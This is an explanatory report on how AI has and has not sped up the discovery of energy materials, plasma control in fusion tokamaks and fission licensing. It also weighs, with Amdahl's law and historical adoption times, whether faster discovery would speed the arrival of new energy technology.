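Radical AI, a start-up that builds self-driving laboratories for alloys, has reported making and characterising 1,200 alloys in six months, according to Latent Space's podcast *The Self-Driving Lab*. The podcast compares this with a US government programme that aimed for 500 in a year and calls it a nearly tenfold speed-up, although the figures imply slightly less than fivefold.

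Radical's AI also proposed 300 new materials, which the company tested. The company considers the properties of ten of them better than anything available, and is developing those ten for commercial use, mainly in aerospace and defence. Outsiders cannot check the claim without the data. Joseph Krause, the company's founder, counts a new material as a discovery only once it is inside the phone in your hand, and none of the ten had met that standard when he gave the interview.

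Less evidence is available for Radical's better-funded rivals. When Lila Sciences launched in March 2025, it said its system had found catalysts free of platinum-group metals for making hydrogen, but the announcement alone isn't enough for other chemists to test how active the catalysts are or how long they last. Periodic Labs has explained in some detail how it plans to look for superconductors, but a plan can't be compared with the measured results from CRESt or Northwestern.

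The national laboratories' newest work is mostly on tools. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complicated type of materials simulation from start to finish. PNNL's AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own work, but Rock-Torcivia's *Inside AutoLabs* (2026) reports that it still needs an expert. Both could save researchers a lot of time, but neither has found a new energy material yet.

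A complete loop from database to factory is still a proposal. *Closed-Loop Discovery of Energy Materials Empowered by Artificial Intelligence Models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for future research. *AI-Powered Closed-Loop System Could Accelerate the Discovery of Energy Materials* (Tohoku University, 2026) lists three obstacles: a lack of standardised databases, unreliable models and the cost of experiments.

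### The withdrawn MIT paper

MIT has disowned a study that is sometimes cited as evidence that AI has already transformed materials research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics, claimed that when a large American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company developed 17% more product prototypes.

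The paper was widely covered in the press, and leading economists praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The preprint server withdrew it.

The figures are still easy to find in articles and presentations from before the withdrawal. They were attractive because they seemed to measure AI's effect on a company's products, which the laboratory studies leave out. Without the paper, there is no comparable evidence for that effect. AI may still have such an effect, and a company that had measured it might prefer not to tell its competitors.

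### Speed, usefulness and sales

The table gives counts for the projects that have published enough to compare. "Made" means someone produced the material, whether or not it was new.

| Project | Proposed | Made | Tested in a working device | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | About 380,000 stable crystals | 736, independently of GNoME | None reported | None known |
| A-Lab | 57 targets | 36 | None reported | None known |
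| Microsoft and PNNL | 23, from 32 million candidates | 1 taken forward | 1, in coin cells | None known |
| MatterGen's test | 1 compound chosen for the laboratory | 1, known since 1971 | None reported | None known |
| Florida test of databases | 34 compounds | 6 in a predicted stable structure, 3 of them clearly new | None reported | None known |
| CRESt | More than 900 chemistries | More than 900 | 1, in a fuel cell | None known |
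| Radical AI | 300 materials | 300 | Not published | None known; 10 in development |

AI has clearly made the search faster. It was about 30 times faster for the charging schedules and 165 times faster for the propylene catalyst, though each figure depends on how slow the researchers assume the older method would have been. These figures measure the speedup in finding a promising recipe, not in bringing it to market.

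The projects that came closest to producing something useful tested directly for usefulness. CRESt measured electrical performance and the ruthenium search also covered durability, while GNoME checked only whether a crystal should be stable. A better computer model might fix some of GNoME's errors, such as its neglect of disorder, but it could not replace CRESt's measurements, because nobody can yet reliably calculate how an eight-element catalyst will perform in a fuel cell.

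None of these results required a self-improving system. GNoME and CRESt learned from each round, but people designed the learning procedure and the systems did not change it. The agent that chose Sr2ZnP2 ran on Claude Opus 5.5, whose developer uses AI heavily in its own research, so partial self-improvement may have helped indirectly. But the agent did little better than the existing literature until researchers gave it ten years of materials data.

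There is no well-documented case of an AI-discovered energy material in ordinary commercial use. The closest candidates are battery electrolytes. In January 2025, the American battery company SES AI presented a cell for robots and drones with an electrolyte that the company credited to AI. Companies usually keep such formulas secret, so it is difficult to tell whether the AI discovered a new molecule or helped chemists adjust an existing mixture.

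## What AI has contributed to fusion and fission

The best-measured gains from AI in fusion have been in controlling the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, and those in fission have been in drafting licence documents. AI has not yet led to the approval of a wall material, fuel or power station in either field, and the tests needed for approval are slow.

### What a tokamak has to control

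A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. The plasma in a power plant would have to exceed 100 million degrees Celsius, and it can damage the vessel if it hits the wall. Operators control the plasma's position, shape and electric current by changing the voltages on magnetic coils. This is difficult because each coil affects several of these at once. Stretching the plasma vertically also helps it retain heat but makes it more likely to shoot up or down into the wall.

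Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback controllers for current, position and shape, tuned so that they don't interfere with one another. This works well, but each new plasma shape requires a lot of engineering. A learned controller avoids much of that work by using a neural network to read the sensors and set the coil voltages. Researchers train the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a formula scores the plasma each series of commands produces.

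### The TCV experiment

Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a small neural network that commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. During training, a much larger network estimated how good each action would turn out to be, but only the small one had to run on the machine.

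The researchers varied the simulated plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, and included delays and noise in the sensors. They also ended a simulation whenever the plasma exceeded an operating limit or entered conditions the simulator was known to model badly. The network then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the network after a fraction of a second.

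In the basic test, the average error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable aims. In another test, the network stabilised a tall plasma whose vertical instability grew at a rate of 1.4 kilohertz, so the network could send only about seven commands before a disturbance nearly tripled in size.

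The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think that existing methods could probably have done this, though with much more engineering work. The main gain was therefore flexibility, because the researchers got a new shape by adjusting the scoring formula and training another network.

Learned control still suffered from steady-state errors, inaccurate plasma shapes and slow training. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by DeepMind and the TCV team, aimed to correct these problems. Shape accuracy improved by up to 65% in simulation, and new tasks took a third of the training time or less. Further experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

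### Avoiding an instability on DIII-D

The TCV network controlled the plasma's outline, while an experiment on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, dealt with instability in the plasma's interior. As the pressure rises, the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma can tear and reconnect. This tearing instability is the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes confinement. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France.

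Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used two networks. One predicted the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The other learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape, using the reward

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a normalised measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing and k is the highest likelihood the researchers would tolerate. If k is 0.5 and β is 2, a likelihood of 0.4 earns a reward of 2, while 0.6 earns −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure only as long as it stays below the threshold.

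Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, a plasma developed a tear after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. The learned controller with k at 0.5 kept a similar plasma going until its planned end. That run performed better over its full length than a cautious conventional run at a pressure of 1.7. The plasma also lasted with k at 0.7, but it was less stable.

The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. The prediction model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at a minimum that the researchers had set for another reason and had not included in the training. This is an ordinary engineering mistake, but it shows that a controller can learn its task well and still fail because the real machine has a limit that was missing from the training environment.

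The Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) says the method should speed up the commercialisation of fusion. Seo and colleagues more cautiously call their work a proof of concept. Their main comparison uses one plasma for each setting, so chance may account for some of the difference between settings.

### Learned control in 2025 and 2026

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a common framework for AI controllers on that machine. Researchers have used it in five sets of experiments, including one on tearing and one on the plasma's internal profile. Its target cycle time is 5 to 50 milliseconds. If an essential measurement is missing, the model that needs it does not run, and lower-level software can reject a request for too much beam power. One common way of installing models limits each file to about 3 megabytes.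 Narrow models suit this work because a large language model is thousands of times bigger and would be far too slow.

Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, trained controllers for how temperature and rotation vary from the plasma's centre to its edge. They ruled out training the controllers on the live machine because of the danger and cost. Physics simulators don't predict these profiles reliably, so the team trained a simulator on records of about 16,000 past DIII-D plasmas.

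Two plasmas can look alike at one moment and then behave differently, so the controller also receives a summary of what has happened so far. Another network converts the clean measurements reconstructed after an experiment into the noisier ones available during it. The controller tracked its targets substantially better in simulation. It has also run on DIII-D, where Sonker and colleagues claim only to have shown that the method is feasible.

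The 16,000 plasmas lasted four or five seconds each, so more than a decade of experiments produced about 20 hours of plasma. Over those years, engineers changed the machine's sensors, heating systems and walls, so some of the data come from a slightly different tokamak. The learned simulator partly makes up for the shortage of data, but it can't be trusted far beyond the conditions in those 20 hours.

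AI control has also progressed on other machines. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on MAST Upgrade in the UK, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites studies for tokamaks in China and South Korea, some only in simulation. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a newer method, but lists routine use as future work. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) notes that most machine-learning control tools for tokamaks have been stand-alone demonstrations.

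All of these controllers are narrow models. People chose their goals, training data and limits, and none of the controllers designed its successor.

### DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems are applying this experience to SPARC, a new machine in Massachusetts. When they announced the partnership in October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that SPARC was due to be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. The results in the announcement therefore come from preparation and simulation.

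Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes work in three parts. A simulator called TORAX calculates how heat, current and matter move through the plasma. It solves physics equations and can include learned models where the full calculation would be slow. AI then searches for settings that produce the most fusion power within the machine's limits. Reinforcement learning may also find ways to sweep the escaping heat along the wall so it doesn't concentrate on one spot.

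TORAX can run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC runs one. A manager at Commonwealth Fusion Systems says it has saved the company "countless hours" in setting up simulations. This is plausible because engineers there use it daily, but it's a customer's endorsement, not a measurement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* also describes improving SPARC's operation as something the partners will explore.

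Google has a financial interest in the outcome. It has invested in the company, and World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for power from future fusion plant* reports that Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from ARC, the company's first planned power plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the 400-megawatt plant is expected to connect to the grid in the early 2030s.

AlphaEvolve, one of the search tools, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It is linked to partial self-improvement because Google has also used it to shorten the training of its Gemini models by about 1%. For SPARC, it searches for better operating plans, which do not improve AlphaEvolve itself.

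### Designing stellarators

A stellarator confines plasma with twisted coils and needs no large current in the plasma, so it largely avoids the disruptions that threaten tokamaks. However, its shape is very hard to design, and physicists have used computers to help for decades. Long before language models could help with such work, they used numerical optimisation to design Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, which started up in 2015.

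*Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (2026) adds a research agent to stellarator optimization. A language model chooses which design to work on, which parts of its shape to vary and how much computing to use. Conventional physics software then does the calculations and accepts or rejects the result, so the agent can't approve its own work.

In a selected group of runs, the number of designs that met all the requirements rose from 5 to 19. In one long run, the agent achieved a 9.1-fold reduction in the error in a magnetic symmetry that helps confine particles, and also repaired two other faults. This is the clearest fusion result so far from a general model, but it is a proof of concept in simulation. The study covers the shape of the plasma, and engineers would still have to design coils that produce it and build them accurately enough.

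### Walls, tritium and net electricity

SPARC aims to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat its plasma. This would be an important achievement, but a power station has to do considerably more. Its net electrical output is roughly

net output = η(F + H) − H/e − A

where F is the fusion power, H is the heating that reaches the plasma, η is the share of heat that becomes electricity, e is the efficiency of the heaters and A is the power for everything else. To take invented numbers, let H be 50 megawatts, η be 40% and e be 50%. If the fusion power equals the heating power, the plant generates 40 megawatts while its heaters alone consume 100. F has to reach 200 megawatts just to supply the heaters.

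Better plasma control could allow higher pressures and fewer interruptions, and it can spread the heat that hits the wall. But the wall of a fusion power plant would also face years of neutrons with much more energy than most neutrons in a fission reactor, and no existing facility can reproduce that exposure on full-sized parts. IFMIF-DONES, a neutron source under construction in Spain, should eventually irradiate small samples. Until then, an AI that predicts how a new steel will behave has very little relevant training data.

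Fuel supply poses a similar problem. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock by most estimates. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make a replacement by striking lithium in a layer around the plasma. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed by the steel, so the layer also needs a material that multiplies neutrons. AI can improve the layer's design in simulation, but only a machine with a powerful tritium-burning plasma can show whether the whole system recovers enough fuel.

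Such machines are rare. The Joint European Torus, one of the few tokamaks ever to use tritium, closed in December 2023. Its last energy record was 69 megajoules from a single plasma, or about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat.

### Reactor design and operation

Fission researchers have operating reactors and decades of data, and they use AI mostly to speed up simulations and spot faults. In 2021, Sobes and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an algorithm to reshape the cooling channels of a proposed reactor core. It produced shapes that people would be unlikely to draw. The new design made the temperature across the core about three times as even by their chosen measure, but nobody has built it.

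At Argonne National Laboratory, a program called PRO-AID compares sensor readings with what physics predicts and estimates which part has failed. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes a test with an artificial sensor error. The test is useful partly because operators need to know whether a pump is faulty or only its gauge.

General models have also reached power plants. According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), companies have offered AI tools to nearly all 94 US reactors, and most have accepted. One tool is NIVA, an assistant that the start-up Atomic Canyon launched in August. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that aims to automate reactor control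 as well as reduce paperwork. Automatic reactor control would need much stronger evidence than an assistant that drafts maintenance forms, because a person has time to catch mistakes in a form.

### Drafting a licence application

The Department of Energy (2026) reports that Everstar's AI tool Gordian turned a safety analysis for a gas-cooled fission reactor into 208 pages of a licence application in one day. A human team typically needs four to six weeks for this work.

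*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the 208 pages were one chapter, which an expert judged to be of the quality expected from a first draft. The chapter was incomplete because the source documents were preliminary, but Gordian also identified missing and inconsistent information. The tool retrieves passages from source documents and cites them, which makes it less likely to invent information. Experts wrote the instructions for each step.

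Gordian sometimes failed to distinguish safety limits from operating ranges. An operating range is where a temperature or pressure normally stays, while a safety limit is the value it must never exceed. Confusing them in a licence application is a serious error, and one that might look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the reactor. The actual time saved depends on how long experts take to find such errors, which the one-day figure doesn't include.

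The department also cites a study suggesting that AI could cut both drafting and review times by up to 50%. Akshay Dave's team at Argonne estimates larger savings. It examined more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95% of the exchanges between regulator and applicant involved no issue that would block approval. The team proposes that AI agents handle such exchanges, and estimates that a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for the NuScale reactor around 2020.

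Dave also gives a 65% saving in time and up to 77% in labour. The 65% must be measured from a different starting point, because cutting seven years to 15 months would save 82%. These figures are projections for a system that industry and government have yet to adopt.

### Are reviews getting faster?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has started using AI, which its chief data officer, Basia Sall, says is already shortening reviews. The reduction is a matter of months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. Three months earlier, Sall had told FedScoop that the agency was taking "small steps" because adopting AI too fast could set it back (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

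Reviews have become faster. According to an NRC table, the agency reviewed TerraPower's construction permit for a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The review of Kairos Power's Hermes 1 test reactor took 18 months instead of 21, and that of its successor, Hermes 2, took 10 instead of 14.

AI can't explain all of this. The NRC issued both Hermes permits by the end of 2024, and an NRC presentation dates the agency's first internal AI tool to 2025. The two Hermes designs are also very similar, so reviewers could reuse earlier work. Rules are changing too, and *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reports that applicants can now use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. To measure AI's contribution, the NRC would have to compare similar applications reviewed with and without it, under the same rules.

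The drafting tools are general language models with specialised instructions and documents, and none of the reported savings required a system that improves itself.

### Irradiation tests and construction

Apart from proliferation concerns, which affect some new fuels, the main difficulty in testing fuels and structural materials for a licence is time. Neutrons knock atoms out of place, gases build up inside the material, and metals swell or become brittle. The minimum length of a test is

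test time = required dose ÷ dose rate

Suppose a steel must withstand enough neutrons to displace each atom 100 times on average, and a test reactor can deliver 20 displacements per atom a year, so the test takes five years. An AI that narrows 50 candidate steels to five saves a great deal of money and scarce reactor space, but testing those five still takes five years. Ion beams can cause similar damage in days, though only in a very thin layer, so researchers use them mainly for screening.

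Fuel tests also have to show that failures are rare. In AGR-1, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 coated fuel particles for the equivalent of 620 days at full power, spread over almost three years. None of the coatings failed completely. If none of n independent samples fail, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here means 1 in 100,000. A model could generate a better coating design, but a regulator would still want to see many of the new particles survive.

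AI may also reduce the number of tests by predicting how brittle a reactor's pressure vessel will become. Researchers have trained models for this on steel samples from operating reactors, and the predictions are most reliable for steels and conditions like those in the data. A new alloy for a hotter reactor has no such data. Alloy 617, a nickel alloy for high-temperature reactors, entered the US engineering code only after a 12-year campaign, partly because metals stretch very slowly under load at high temperature.

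There is even less evidence that AI helps with construction planning. Westinghouse and Google announced in 2025 that they had used AI to generate and order work packages for the AP1000, the type of reactor built at Vogtle. Better scheduling could help, since crews at a nuclear site often wait for parts, drawings or inspections. But a schedule that looks efficient can still fall behind when a supplier delivers late or a weld fails inspection. Nobody has completed a reactor with this system, so its effect on cost and construction time is unknown.

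## How much faster discovery would speed up energy technology

If discovery is only a small part of an energy project's timeline, even a very large speedup in discovery may hardly change when the project is finished. The effect depends on how much of the timeline comes after discovery and on whether AI can shorten that part too.

### The bottleneck argument

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to projects. If a share p of a project's time goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives

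overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new battery takes 20 years to go from first idea to wide use, and discovery accounts for 4 of them, so p is 0.2. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 16.4, a speed-up of 1.22. If discovery were instant, the project would still take 16 years, a speed-up of 1.25 and a further saving of less than five months.

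In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. The company expects similar limits elsewhere, saying that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production and that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The same limit applies to learning how a reactor vessel holds up over decades.

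Economists apply a similar argument to whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slow tasks "weak links" because they hold back output even when everything around them gets faster. Their preliminary estimates suggest that automation has helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. On this view, AI could raise growth considerably, but the tasks it can't yet do would prevent explosive growth.

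### Shorter later stages and fewer failures

Amdahl's formula leaves the other 16 years of the battery project untouched, and that may be too pessimistic. With several stages, each with its own share and its own speed-up, the formula becomes

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

Doubling the speed of everything after discovery would save 8 years, twice as much as instant discovery would. If discovery were also ten times as fast, the project would take 8.4 years, making it 2.4 times as fast overall.

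AI already helps with some of the later work, such as drafting licence applications and predicting a battery's life from its first cycles. It can probably speed up design and paperwork more than slow physical tests. IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) predicts that testing will become the main bottleneck as AI proposes more materials. It recommends an $80 million programme at the Department of Energy for self-driving laboratories, which it says can run hundreds of experiments a day and do years of research in weeks or months. Such laboratories would do much less to speed up lifetime tests and scale-up.

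Better candidates could also fail less often. If each candidate has a chance q of surviving scale-up, and a company tries them one after another, it will need 1/q attempts on average. Raising q from 10% to 30% cuts that average from 10 to 3.3. If each attempt takes three years, the expected wait falls from 30 years to 10. A calculation that covers only the successful project misses this gain because it leaves out the years spent on failures.

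Companies with enough money try several candidates at once, so a higher q mostly improves their odds that at least one works. With five parallel attempts, increasing q from 10% to 30% raises those odds from 41% to 83%, assuming the failures are independent. If one AI model picked all five candidates, they may share a flaw that the model cannot detect. Many of GNoME's crystals shared such a flaw because its calculations ignored disorder.

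Nobody has published enough data on AI-selected energy materials to show whether q, the scale-up success rate, has risen. Northwestern researchers considered durability from the start of their search for ruthenium catalysts, an approach that ought to raise q. Searching for conductivity alone might lower it.

### How long energy technologies have taken

The 20-year battery project is invented, but *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured how long 13 real innovations took. It timed each one from the first laboratory prototype until use reached 20% of its peak, or 20% of its current level if use was still growing. The median was 32 years. It was 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the other nine products, which included phones, televisions and light bulbs.

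| Technology and market | First prototype | On the market | In wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on the grid, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, worldwide | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |

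If an AI had instantly completed all the work that preceded market entry, wind and solar power would each still have needed 18 years to reach wide use, and lithium-ion batteries 15. Much of the discovery had also happened before the measured period began. Physicists knew about the photovoltaic effect in the 1870s, about 75 years before Bell Laboratories made its silicon cell.

However, p can't be calculated from these figures, because the years before market entry include engineering, demonstration and waiting as well as research. Solar cells powered a satellite in 1958, but it took decades to make them cheap enough for the grid. Better materials research might have shortened that period, but it would not have lifted the European restriction on gas-fired power from 1975 to 1990, which kept combined-cycle turbines out of the British market.

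The sample is small and contains only successes. The dates for technologies still growing may also be too early, since they would reach 20% of a larger eventual peak later. Gross and colleagues nevertheless conclude fairly firmly that climate policy risks taking too long if it relies mainly on research into breakthroughs.

Researchers reported the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and the first commercial panels combining perovskite with silicon shipped in 2024. Perovskites therefore took 15 years to reach the market, much less than the 37 years silicon cells took to reach the German grid, though perovskite developers could use the existing silicon industry. For new materials in general, IFP gives an average of 20 years from laboratory to deployment.

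Historians disagree about how fast countries can switch to a new energy technology once it exists. The fastest switch within a single sector in *Historical energy transitions* took 30 years, but *How Long Will It Take?*, a 2016 paper by Benjamin Sovacool, lists ten switches that took between 1 and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. One of the ten is French nuclear power, which took about a decade by Sovacool's count and 39 years according to Gross and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because Gross and colleagues count from 1941, while Sovacool counts only the switch itself.

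Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied to Sovacool in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*. According to Gross and colleagues' summary of the reply, the fast cases were mostly substitutes for something people already used, technologies already tried in other markets, or products with obvious benefits to the buyer. Slow transitions also needed new infrastructure and institutions.

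AI's discoveries would probably reach users at very different speeds. A better liquid electrolyte that works in existing battery factories could replace the current one with few other changes. A fusion plant needs suppliers, trained operators and rules that mostly don't exist yet, so even a perfect wall material would leave a lot to do.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Discovery itself may also resist a speed-up. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues write

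growth rate = research productivity × research effort

where effort is roughly the number of researchers. They found that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so growth held up only because the number of researchers kept rising.

Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold overnight and keeps it there. Suppose also that research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress, however quickly that progress comes. Technology at first advances ten times as fast as before, then slows as the easier ideas run out. After about 17 years it is back to its old pace, having made 43 years' worth of progress.

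Under the same assumptions, achieving Socher's predicted century of breakthroughs in a decade would take about 390 times today's research effort for the full ten years. That is conceivable for software, since a company with enough processors can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it likes. But research on energy materials also needs furnaces, test cells and irradiation reactors, and building 390 times as many would be a huge construction project. The 13-year figure also comes from the whole economy, and energy research may run out of easy ideas faster or slower.

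If AI keeps improving the AI that does the research, research effort would keep growing instead of rising once. Progress could then, in principle, keep accelerating, but Genewein and colleagues say that in finite systems, friction usually slows such growth into an S-curve well before the curve becomes vertical. Nobody knows when that slowdown would come for AI research.

### Robot factories and broad automation

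Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studies what might follow if AI research sped up sharply. Two of its scenarios matter for energy. In a technological explosion, AI systems invent things much faster than people could. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first and robots later. They think robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year.

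*The AI Industrial Explosion* checks the second scenario against US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It replaces all human labour with robots and computers, reinvests all output and allows no other new technology. With factories running around the clock, such an economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year. The doubling time is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate

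or about ten and a half months. The robots barely slow it down. At $30,000 each, a humanoid robot doing $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about six weeks.

Energy requirements would slow an industrial explosion. In an all-electric economy running on solar panels and batteries, the growth rate falls to 0.45 per year and the doubling time rises to about 18 months, or about 17 months with nuclear power. Better energy technology could therefore speed up the explosion, but the calculation doesn't depend on new discoveries. An economy that doubled every 18 months could expand its electricity supply enormously with the solar panels and batteries people already know how to make.

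Construction time also slows growth, because each part of a building sits unused for about half of that time on average. If this average delay is two years for all buildings, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.49. A nuclear plant that took ten years to build would have an average delay of about five years, though the factories around it might be built much faster. The tables also leave out planning disputes and licensing hearings. And machinery's share of output in today's economy would first have to rise about 16-fold, which would take several years.

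AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar doubling time from similar input-output tables. Both articles assume AI that can do physical as well as mental work. The AI Frontiers article considers the machinery for this relatively easy to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says current robots may lack the necessary dexterity and intelligence, but expects advanced AI to solve those problems. This assumption is probably the weakest step, because input-output tables can show what a robot economy would need but not whether anyone can make the robots.

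Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related argument for Epoch AI in 2025. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and a smaller part from research. Research departments account for only a modest share of past productivity growth, and an AI that could do everything a researcher does, including the physical work, could also do many other jobs. For energy, this means AI able to fit pipes, run production lines and inspect welds might help more than AI that finds new materials. This fits Amdahl's law, since those jobs take up many of the years after discovery.

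Even so, Erdil has been cautious about how far this would go. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which he wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, examines nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu think most of these objections are unlikely to be decisive. They call explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would limit production.

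### Can institutions move faster?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. The idea comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

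Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as fixed, however. When someone says that AI will cure most diseases, a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think the discussion should go on to ask whether drug testing can be made faster, for example by doing more of it in simulation.

The same question applies to the invented battery's 16 years. A government could shorten some delays by letting developers share irradiation data, accepting a validated simulation in place of some tests, or hiring more people to connect power plants to the grid. None of these changes requires self-improving AI, and some require no AI at all. Other delays protect people, so a shorter safety test is an improvement only if it still detects the cells that would catch fire.

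Organisations sometimes change very quickly under pressure, and a government that badly wanted cheap power might shorten its procedures more than would be expected from past experience. This is hard to forecast.

### Patel's shorter forecast and Erdil's longer one

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sharply shortened his timeline for superintelligence in November. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. He was more impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, and he thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining known ideas.

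One objection to recursive self-improvement is that it depends on someone choosing a good score to improve, which is hard. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research has many good scores, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that new learning methods tend to work well on problems other than the ones researchers invented them for. For example, researchers first developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. This is a decent reason to expect general gains in reasoning, but all of Patel's measures run on computers.

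Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is much less confident. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by Patel, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress for long with a fixed supply of computers and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

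The date of superintelligence matters less for energy than it seems. Suppose Patel is right, and an AI instantly finds the material for the hypothetical battery in 2030. If the later stages still take 16 years, the battery comes into wide use in 2046, the same year as it would from an ordinary 20-year project started in 2026. If AI also halves the time the later stages take, the battery comes into wide use in 2038.

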